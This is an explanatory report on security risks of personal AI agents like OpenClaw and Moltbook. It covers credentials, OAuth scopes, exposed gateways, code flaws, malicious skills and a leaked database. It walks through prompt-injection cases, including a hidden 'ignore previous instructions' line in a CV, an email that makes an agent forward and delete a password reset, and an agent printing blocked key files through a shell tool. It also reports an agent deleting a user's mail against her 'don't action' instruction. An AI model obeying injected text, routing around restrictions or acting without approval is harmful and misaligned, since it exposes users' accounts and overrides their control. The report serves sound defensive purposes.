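# Personal AI agents with access to private accounts: security risks and the governance of permissions

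## How personal agents get access to accounts, and why it is risky

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user through that user's files, accounts and devices, often while the user is away. People use them to sort mail, answer messages, book restaurants and buy concert tickets. OpenClaw, a free program that users can run on their own machines, drew a large following in early 2026. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots are commercial personal agent services.

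A personal agent needs access to accounts to act for its user. To answer an email, for example, it has to get into the mailbox, and whatever lets the agent in could let somebody else in too. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks extra access makes these systems both more fun to use and more dangerous, and that developers can't easily resolve that tension.

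### How an agent works

A personal agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name the abilities that turn a model into an agent: planning (breaking a task into steps), memory that outlasts a single exchange, and tool use. A tool is any function the model can call, for instance to search the web, read a file or send a message.

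The agent works in a loop. Ordinary software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of the tools and some notes from earlier sessions into one long text, and the model writes a continuation. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, say to fetch unread mail, the software carries it out with the user's credential (anything that proves the right to enter an account) and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then continues from there, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

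The model only writes requests, and the surrounding software carries them out. A limit enforced by that software or by the mail service therefore applies no matter what the model writes. Many set-ups weaken this separation, though, by storing the account credential in a file that one of the agent's own tools can open.

### The ways in

The crudest way to give an agent access is to hand over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to any outside software. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets access to the whole account, and the user cannot limit how long that access lasts or which data it covers. A break-in at any program that holds the password exposes all the data the password protects. The user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which shuts out all the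 others too. Google tells users not to share their password with outside apps because the apps would have full access.

Session cookies are less visible. After a user signs in, the website stores a small file in the browser and accepts it in place of the password until the session ends. An agent that operates the user's own browser gets access to every open session. A thief who copies the cookie can also enter the account without learning the password. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) states that cookies often have long lifetimes, that criminals trade the access, and that no software-only defence on any operating system reliably stops malware from copying them. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that such session secrets not survive a restart. In practice, the user ends a session by signing out or changing the password.

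Google's remedy ties the session to a key inside a security chip. The browser must prove that it holds the key each time it requests a new short-lived cookie, so a copied cookie soon stops working. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that this protection was on by default for Workspace users of Chrome on Windows. It should protect against a thief who copies a cookie to another computer, but not against an agent on the user's own computer that follows a stranger's instructions during a live session.

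An API key is a string that a service issues to an account holder so that programs can call the service, often at the holder's expense. Anyone who has the key can add charges to the holder's bill or read any data the key gives access to. Keys commonly work until their owner deletes or replaces them through the service.

OAuth is the common standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another. It exists largely to end password sharing. The agent sends the user to the account provider's own sign-in page, so it never receives the password. The user signs in there, sees a list of requested permissions, and agrees or refuses. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string with a particular scope (the actions and data it permits) and lifetime.

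A stolen token's scope determines what a thief can do with it. Google offers one Gmail scope that permits only viewing messages and settings, another that permits only sending, and a third that permits reading, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail. It advises developers to request the narrowest scope they need.

Access tokens expire, but Google and other providers can also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones run out. An agent that works while its user is asleep more or less needs one. Watson (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that OAuth sets no expiry for refresh tokens, though many providers now limit their lifetimes, partly because some data, such as mail or health records, is too sensitive for indefinite access. A thief who gets the refresh token, along with the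 agent's client secret if the provider requires one, can keep getting new access tokens.

Withdrawing a grant is easy if the user knows where to look. Notebookcheck lists six situations in which a Google grant ends: the user removes it, nobody uses it for six months, the password changes and the grant covers Gmail, the account has too many active grants, a time limit runs out, or an administrator restricts the service. A user who only changes the password may therefore leave some grants active. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting service, from this revocation, even when they read mail. Removing the app by name on the account page is more reliable, but it only stops new access. Google notes that the user may have to ask the app's maker to delete the data it already has.

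Access to local files can include all of the above. An agent that runs with its user's full rights can open anything the user can, including the browser's stored cookies and any file of API keys. This access does not expire, and there is no token to cancel. To end it, the user has to uninstall or confine the agent. After a theft, the user also has to replace each exposed credential individually.

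In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the software developer Simon Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, a Google coding tool. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in one-pixel type for the agent to collect the user's Amazon cloud keys and put them into a web address. The agent's file reader blocked access to the file containing the keys, but the agent found it could print the file with a command-line tool that lacked this restriction. Willison advises assuming that such leaks will happen and letting coding agents see only keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

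### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The Antigravity attack used prompt injection and required no malware or stolen password. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in something an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The software pastes the CV below the recruiter's instruction, and the model continues the combined text. The candidate gets the interview just by sending in a document, without ever having access to the system.

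Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in one stream. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are commands and which are data. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. David C argues that the analogy is misleading, because a language model has no such separation to enforce and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

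Developers train models to give priority to their instructions, label outside text as data, and scan for known attacks. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rephrasing and retrying, which is why Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure. Models have improved since he wrote that. In summer 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned a test of its coding agent in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, though Willison wants more independent confirmation.

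Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's and let the compiler overwrite the records.

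Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority apart. He proposed giving the program a separate permission with each file, so that debugging output could go only where the user was already allowed to write. A personal agent is in the compiler's position because it holds its owner's rights while reading other people's text. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", since engineers could rebuild the compiler to separate its two authorities but cannot do the same inside a model. He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule is severe, because an agent that had just read a stranger's email could do no more in the mailbox than the stranger could.

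### When a misled agent can leak data

Willison's looser rule is that users should never let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to send information out. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

A mailbox gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. The route by which data leaves can be hard to spot, because any request to a website carries information in the address. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the Claude chatbot. Claude's browsing tool refused to open addresses that the model had made up, but it did follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and posted a notice there asking AI assistants to find their user's profile letter by letter. Claude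 followed the links, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

Suppose an agent has a web browser and a Gmail token that lets it read and send mail. Its user has asked it to go through the new mail each morning and deal with whatever it can. An attacker knows only the user's email address.

1. The attacker visits an online shop where the user has an account, clicks "forgot password" and enters the user's address. The shop emails a reset link to the user.
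2. The attacker sends the user an email addressed to "the assistant". It says that the user wants password-reset messages forwarded to the sender and then deleted. (Willison's article has a sample much like this, complete with a compliment for the assistant's good work.)
3. In the morning the agent fetches both messages, and the software pastes them in below the user's request to deal with the mail.
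4. The model writes a request to forward the reset message. Gmail checks the token, finds that it permits sending, and sends the message.
5. The model writes a second request, and the reset message goes into the trash.
6. The attacker opens the link, if it has not yet expired, and sets a new password for the shop.

Access to the mailbox was enough, even though the agent never held a credential for the shop, because many services treat control of a mailbox as proof of identity.

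Blocking the agent's ability to send data out would stop this attack. If the agent had a read-only token, Gmail would reject the forwarding request in step 4 even if the email had misled the model. The agent's browser also can't be free to open any site, or the attacker will reword the email to make the agent open a web address with the reset link added to the end. Removing either of the other conditions is harder. An agent that cannot see private mail can't do this job, and one that reads only mail from known senders is still vulnerable to an email from a friend's hijacked account. Willison also thinks the outbound path is generally the easiest to block, and he welcomed Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026 that limits outbound requests.

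This restriction also stops the agent from replying to anyone. A sensible compromise would let it write drafts for the user to send, but none of the Gmail scopes Google lists allows drafting without sending. A user who wants drafts has to grant both permissions and trust the agent's software not to send the drafts itself.

### Four sources of harm

Preventing an agent from sending anything out does not stop all the harm an outsider can cause by misleading it. The agent can still obey a hostile email that tells it to delete files. Harm can also occur without an outsider misleading the agent.

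Agents also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Willison treats this as a separate safety problem, citing agents that delete the wrong files or clear a live database. Narrow permissions and backups help here, but a filter for hostile text does not, because there is no hostile text to find.

Attackers can also break into the ordinary software around the agent, however well the model resists manipulation. They can use malware to copy cookies, or pose as one of the user's own devices to connect to OpenClaw's gateway, the component that routes messages to the agent. Jin and colleagues list the latter as one entry point. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that OpenClaw's security problems are mostly familiar ones, such as permissions that someone accidentally set too wide. Skills, the add-ons of instructions and code that teach an agent new tasks, allow both kinds of attack, because a malicious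 skill can mislead the agent with its text or attack the computer directly with its code.

Finally, the company that runs an agent may leak or misuse the data it holds. A hosted agent's provider may keep the tokens, the messages the agent has read and the agent's memory, outside the user's control. An approval prompt on the user's phone does not stop an employee from browsing the stored mail or a thief from copying the provider's database. Google requires developers to go through a security assessment if they store data from Gmail's most sensitive scopes on servers or transmit it. This gives users some protection, but only for data obtained through Google's scopes, so the requirement does not cover a provider that uses the user's Google password instead.

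## OpenClaw: an agent that runs with all of its user's access

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a small tool for sending and automatically answering WhatsApp messages. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, publishes the source code. Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its code history: warelay in November, Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The switch to Moltbot came after Anthropic objected that "Clawd" was too close to Claude. According to *OpenClaw security 101*, a guide from the security company Adversa AI (Sergey, 2026), scammers grabbed the abandoned Clawdbot accounts on X and GitHub within about ten seconds and used them to promote a fake cryptocurrency.

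In mid-February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. Fort wrote the next day in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that OpenClaw was becoming a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. By then 200,000 GitHub users had starred the project.

The United Nations University collected stories from early users that show some of OpenClaw's appeal. One agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. Another, without being asked, sent a legal rebuttal to an insurer that had refused a claim. A third set up a dating profile for its owner and started screening matches.

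### How OpenClaw is built

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a single program that runs continuously in the background on the user's own computer or a rented server. It receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage and other chat apps, passes each one to the right conversation and returns the agent's answers. A user on a train can operate their computer at home by texting the agent. Jin and colleagues call the gateway a key trust boundary because it also controls which people and devices may connect.

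OpenClaw can act without a message from anyone. A "heartbeat" starts the model at intervals to review recent events and decide whether to do something. *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* credits this feature with making the agent feel alive. It can also be expensive. Sergey describes a developer, Benjamin De Kraker, whose agent cost $20 overnight because it checked the time every half hour and sent the model about 120,000 tokens of accumulated context each time.

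OpenClaw keeps its personality, rules and memories in ordinary text files, which it rewrites as it runs. The user can easily read and correct these files, but an attacker can also leave instructions in them for the agent to follow later. Sergey reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks counts persistent memory as a fourth danger, added to Willison's lethal trifecta, because an attacker can plant harmless-looking fragments on different days that form an attack only when combined.

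Users share skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts, through a public registry called ClawHub.

OpenClaw also kept its credentials in readable files. Sergey lists API keys, WhatsApp credentials, and Telegram and Discord tokens, all unencrypted in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* adds that every skill reads the same file of API keys, so a skill for checking the weather could also read the key used to pay for the model. (Auth0 sells login and authorisation services, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description of the design is accurate.) Version 2.0 moved session records into a database file, as Pogorelec (2026) reported at the end of August in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. SQLite doesn't encrypt its contents by default, so the move shouldn't count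 as protection against theft.

OpenClaw runs with its user's access rights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that every stage of the software has the same privileges, from the part that assembles the prompt to the part that runs commands. No internal barrier stops a fault in one stage from affecting the others.

OpenClaw presumably has such broad access because users want an agent that can do whatever they could do at the keyboard. It even writes new code for tasks it has no tool for, and it's hard to grant narrow permissions for a task that nobody has thought of yet. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop.

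### Gateways open to the internet

In late January 2026, researchers began finding users' OpenClaw gateways on the public internet. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* traces the problem to a mistake about which connections were local.

Every computer can reach itself at the address 127.0.0.1. The gateway accepted requests from that address without a password, on the assumption that they came from the owner's machine. But an owner who wanted to reach the agent from elsewhere might install a reverse proxy, a program that takes requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same machine. If the owner configured the proxy badly, every request seemed to come from 127.0.0.1, and the gateway gave strangers the same access as the owner.

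Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, got into exposed installations and found Anthropic API keys, Telegram tokens, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could send messages as the user and run commands with full administrator rights.

Estimates of how many gateways were exposed vary widely. Kaspersky and Sergey give the January figures. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports a later count from the security company Cyera, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites the largest estimate.

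| Date | Count | Who counted, and how | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | A researcher known as @fmdz387, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices | Installations with no authentication | Kaspersky |
| 25 January | Hundreds, including eight fully open | O'Reilly's write-up, with Shodan scans | Reachable installations, and those with no authentication | Sergey |
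| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, a company that scans the internet | Reachable installations | Sergey |
| April | About 245,000 | Cyera, alongside its disclosure of four flaws | Publicly accessible servers | ClawSpiral |
| By August | Over 500,000 | Figures from earlier reports | Internet-facing installations, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable | *ASTELD* |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from growth, since OpenClaw gained users very quickly. The rest comes from differences in what people counted as exposed. A gateway that can be reached from the internet but requires a password is much less exposed than one that anybody can enter. In the *ASTELD* figures, about 3% of the reachable installations could be taken over through a known flaw.

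Two researchers counted installations without authentication within days of each other in January. One reported nearly a thousand and the other eight. I would not rely much on either figure, but both researchers found that some owners had left their agents open to anyone.

Over 30% of the installations Censys found ran on Alibaba's cloud service. People who moved their agent off their own computer for safety may have made it easier to find, because a rented server usually has a public address, while a home computer is usually behind a router that blocks incoming connections.

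### Flaws in the code

In January, a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) let an attacker take over an agent whose owner visited a malicious web page, even if the agent's gateway was not reachable from the internet.

OpenClaw's control page runs in the browser and stores a token for the gateway. A link could set which gateway the page connected to, and the page would send the token there without checking the address. An attacker could use such a link to connect the page to their own server and collect the token. The attacker's web page could then use the victim's browser to connect to the victim's real gateway. The local-only restriction did not block this connection because the browser was on the same machine, and the gateway accepted connections started by any website.

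The stolen token also gave the attacker control of the safety settings. In Sergey's account, the attacker turns off approval prompts, moves commands out of their container (a closed-off environment on the same machine) and then runs any command they like. Steinberger's team released a fix on 30 January. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre told users to install updates immediately.

Snyk, a company that tracks software flaws, lists a related weakness that could let an attacker mislead the model into changing settings reserved for the operator. If those settings control approval prompts, the prompts offer little protection because the agent can turn them off.

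Several flaws arose from the gap between checking an action and carrying it out. Cyera disclosed one in April that affected OpenClaw's sandbox. The software checked that a file was inside the permitted area and then wrote to it, but an attacker could redirect the write between those two steps. The data landed outside the sandbox, where it could alter the configuration or install a lasting backdoor. In another flaw that Cyera disclosed, the shell ran something different from the command OpenClaw had approved. The maintainers have fixed all four of the flaws Cyera disclosed.

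The number of known flaws grew quickly once people started looking. AISLE, whose autonomous AI system searches code for vulnerabilities, had found 15 of the 73 that the project had disclosed by mid-February. Zhang and colleagues later collected 446 advisories about OpenClaw's source code, using about half to write detection rules and the rest to test them. Two standard code scanners caught 21.7% and 13.8% of the test flaws, and the new rules raised those figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The rules also produced many false alarms on live code, so someone still has to check the results by hand.

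Kaspersky also reports that a security audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. The total is a poor measure of danger by itself, because auditors differ in what they count and one flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine matters more than hundreds of minor ones.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is a better guide to what goes wrong in practice. It examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page. The problems were mostly access control failures, leaks of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution of commands. The researchers did not test whether each one was exploitable. The maintainers had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues when the researchers collected them.

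One Reddit report shows how passwords can leak without a flaw in the code. A user asks the agent to debug a project, the agent opens the configuration files to look for the cause, and the passwords in those files end up in the text sent to the model or in the reply.

### Malicious skills on the public registry

Attackers also gained access through ClawHub. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, according to Sergey. Most belonged to a campaign that ran from 27 to 29 January, after the name changes had confused many users.

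The attackers used the same trick in 335 of the 341 skills. Each had the name of a plausible tool, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency tracker, and professional documentation that told the user, under "Prerequisites", to download another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, malware that copies passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials from Macs. The other six skills had working code with a hidden backdoor that gave the attacker remote control.

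In most of these cases, the user installed the malware by hand, so attackers did not need to manipulate the model. A sandbox around the agent would not have contained the malware, because the user ran it outside the sandbox.

Other counts from the period differ. Kaspersky reported that over 230 malicious skills appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Auth0 puts the total at over 800 in February, or roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage is rough, since Kaspersky put the catalogue at around 6,000 skills at about the same time. Even the lowest count is bad for a registry that people use to extend a program with access to their whole computer.

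Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. O'Reilly showed how weak this requirement was by uploading a harmless skill and inflating its download count to over 4,000, after which people in seven countries installed it. Cisco tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and concluded that it was in effect malware.

In June, after the first wave, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs. A sponsored post on Cybersecurity Dive warns that many other agents are adopting the same format for skills, so attackers may be able to reuse their work.

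### The deleted inbox

The best-known accident with OpenClaw involved no attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been using an agent to sort a small test inbox for several weeks. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her mail.

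Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone and failed, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both put the loss at hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a professor who went further, telling a conference audience that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. All of these accounts go back to Yue's own posts.

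Yue blamed compaction. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the agent software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Her test inbox had never been big enough to trigger this, but her real inbox was, and the summary kept the task of cleaning up the inbox but left out the instruction to ask first.

This explains the lost instruction but not why her later messages failed. One plausible reason is that a "stop" sent through a chat app is more text for the agent to process, and a busy agent may not get to it in time or may not follow it. Killing the program works because it stops the software that carries out the deletions.

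As a precaution, Yue had searched the agent's files for instructions to "be proactive" and deleted those she found. Afterwards, the agent apologised and recorded a new rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a file should survive compaction better than a line in a chat if the software reloads the file, but the model still has to follow it.

A read-only token would have prevented the loss. Yue only wanted suggestions, and the agent could have made them without permission to delete mail.

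### What the project has changed

The project put O'Reilly, who had broken into those exposed gateways in January, in charge of security and trust. A copy of its security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.6* names him in that role but also states that the project has no bug bounty or budget for paid reports.

Connections from outside are now much more restricted. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* listed the current defaults:

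- On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine.
- On most chat apps, an unknown person who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message.
- The agent answers only in group chats that the owner has approved.
- A built-in audit command looks for unsafe settings and can repair some of them.

Container images, the ready-made packages that people often use on servers, are an exception because they still accept connections from other machines by default. The maintainers tell users to add authentication. A few workplace chat services are also exceptions because they trust every member of the workspace.

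The security firm Trail of Bits finished a review of OpenClaw's code in September, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The review confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical, and the project fixed everything that needed action. OpenAI, which supports the foundation, arranged the review through its Patch the Planet programme, but Trail of Bits is a separate company.

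Some of the flaws resembled ones from the spring. Permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request went through several steps, and the software sometimes checked one resource and then used another. The reviewers also concluded that if a user withdraws access while an agent is in the middle of a long task, the software has to check again, or the task will continue with the old permission.

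The maintainers have done little to restrict what the agent itself can do. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that commands on the host run without approval prompts by default and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". In a post about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the OpenClaw team likewise says that unattended operation is the default and that users can opt in to reviewed approvals. OpenClaw's September release notes mention automatic command review and a baseline setup command, which suggests that the team is paying some attention to the stricter options.

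OpenClaw is designed for gateways whose users all trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent can use its tools, and by default an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. This design seems reasonable for a personal assistant, as long as users know about it before adding the agent to a family or office chat.

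The project also closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox as well, and this decision is more contentious. Early in 2026, Matvey Kukuy, who runs Archestra.AI, emailed hidden instructions to a mailbox connected to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. Under the current policy, the project would probably close a report like that, because the agent only used access it was supposed to have.

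The maintainers have a reasonable argument for not treating every successful prompt injection as a bug, since nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and the list of bugs would never end. They tell users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and to limit who can talk to it and where it can act. They also admit that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". But by default, a manipulated model can run any command without asking, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

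### How OpenAI runs such agents

OpenAI uses persistent agents of this type internally, with more protection than OpenClaw users get by default. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, online by November 2026, lists the protections as trusted control-plane services, sandboxing through Codex, auto-review, agent identity and observability.

In ordinary security usage, a control plane is the software that manages other programs and sets their limits. Here it is kept separate from the agent. Auto-review means that an automated reviewer examines proposed actions, so a person does not have to approve each one. Giving an agent its own identity lets other systems tell its actions from those of the employee it works for, and lets administrators withdraw its access separately. Observability means keeping records of what the agent did.

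*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands on the user's machine in a sandbox that limits which files they can touch and which network connections they can make. Codex enforces these limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. This would help with a problem like Kukuy's email, because the sandbox can block a command from reading a private key even if the model has been misled into running it.

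A company has staff to build and monitor these safeguards. Someone running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home can turn on a sandbox and approval prompts, but they have to know these options exist and put up with the interruptions.

### A default installation at the end of 2026

If somebody installs the current version on a home computer, connects a mailbox and keeps the other default settings, a stranger scanning the internet should not find the gateway, and one who messages the agent on Telegram should get a pairing code. Attacks that use the January flaws no longer work. In these respects OpenClaw is far safer than it was when it became popular.

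A stranger can reach the model much more easily by email, because the agent reads the mailbox as part of its job and the sender doesn't need to be paired. If the model follows instructions in the email, the agent can run commands and open the user's files without an approval prompt. It can also send what it finds to someone else, because agents with the messaging tool can write across conversations and chat services by default. Whether the attack works depends mainly on the model, and later sections cover how often models resist such attacks.

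ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October experiment in which one user ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's own audit command flagged the combination of web access and no sandbox as critical. Because the experiment involved one person and a very small model, the refusal is weak evidence of how other models would behave. The access to files came from the set-up, so a better model would have it too.

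I think a default installation is therefore reasonably secure against people trying to connect to it, but insecure against anything that misleads the agent. Users can make it safer. Kaspersky recommends running it on a spare computer or rented server, with throwaway accounts for the chat apps. The Reddit users in Akhond and colleagues' study suggested similar precautions, as well as narrower permissions and human approval.

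A sandbox helps protect the computer but does less for the accounts, because even in a perfect sandbox an agent can delete an inbox if it holds a token that allows it. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported a weakness in NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. A malicious web page could reach the program that served the model and plant hidden instructions in every later conversation. NVIDIA had fixed this on macOS and Linux but only added a warning on Windows, and nobody had reported a real attack. Oasis Security, which found the weakness, pointed out that whoever takes over the agent also gets "its access and tools".

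## Moltbook: a social site where agents post and read

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents are the members and people watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Through the site, OpenClaw agents, many of which could already open their owners' mail and files, began routinely reading text from strangers. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that Schlicht said his own OpenClaw agent had built the whole site, and that the site's claimed membership reached 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours.

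### How an agent joins

An owner first has the agent install Moltbook's skill. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then registers with a single request, without a login, and gets an API key that lets it post, comment and vote under its own name. The owner then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional, which may help explain why agents so outnumbered owners.

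The skill also tells the agent to add Moltbook to its regular heartbeat checks. On each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The visits are about four hours apart according to a February description, but 30 minutes apart according to Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Whoever runs that server can therefore change what the agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files with 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found six changes to the instructions. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour at once, and a redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of posts per day. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. An owner who installed the skill was trusting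 Schlicht's server as well as the strangers who posted on the site.

### The open database

Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who had accessed exposed OpenClaw gateways that month, was the first to disclose publicly that Moltbook's database was exposed. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, he had contacted Schlicht about a different flaw, and Schlicht replied that he would give an AI whatever O'Reilly sent him. O'Reilly sent instructions, heard nothing for a day, and then found that anyone could read every agent's API key. 404 Media checked this by changing O'Reilly's own Moltbook account, with his permission.

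Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that a website's code can query directly from a visitor's browser. The browser needs the database's address and a key to do this, so anyone can find both in the page's code. Supabase intends this, because the "publishable" key only identifies the project, unlike the secret API keys that agents use.

The protection comes from row-level security, database rules that limit which rows of each table a requester may read or change. A site might let everyone read posts but let only an agent's owner read its token. With the rules on, a stranger who requests tokens with the public key gets an empty list or an error. Moltbook had no such rules on the tables that mattered, so the public key gave full access. O'Reilly said two short database commands would have protected the agents' keys.

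The cloud security company Wiz found the same hole independently, while browsing the site as ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes asking the database for the names and API keys of three agents, and getting them. The researchers then guessed at table names, and the error messages suggested the real ones. They found about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- about 1.5 million API tokens belonging to agents
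- about 35,000 email addresses, 29,631 of them from people who had signed up for a planned developer product
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing API keys for other services
- records of some 17,000 human owners

Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026), reported that the flaw had exposed the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners, far fewer than 17,000. The two figures probably count different things, since the owners table also held names and X handles, and Wiz's sample query filtered out owners with no email address. Subtracting the 29,631 sign-ups from Wiz's total of 35,000 addresses leaves about 5,400, which is close to Reuters' figure if Wiz rounded down.

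Moltbook closed the holes in about three hours, with Wiz's help:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | It secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
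| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the developer sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

For over an hour after the first fix, strangers could no longer read the agents' tokens but could still rewrite posts. Wiz proved this by editing a live post, which it couldn't change back because a later fix had blocked editing.

Securing the tables did nothing about any tokens that other people had already copied, and Wiz's timeline does not mention replacing them.

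### Hijacked agents and leaked keys

An intruder with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. O'Reilly's example was the agent of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with 1.9 million followers on X, who had praised the site. A cryptocurrency scam in Karpathy's name could have fooled many people before anyone corrected it. But the token works only on Moltbook and doesn't give access to the owner's mailbox or computer. The site can end the intruder's access by replacing the token.

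Leaking a key to another service is worse than leaking a Moltbook key. Wiz found OpenAI API keys in plain text in private messages that agents had sent each other. Fixing Moltbook's database could not make those keys safe again, and an owner who didn't know their agent had sent one would have no reason to cancel it.

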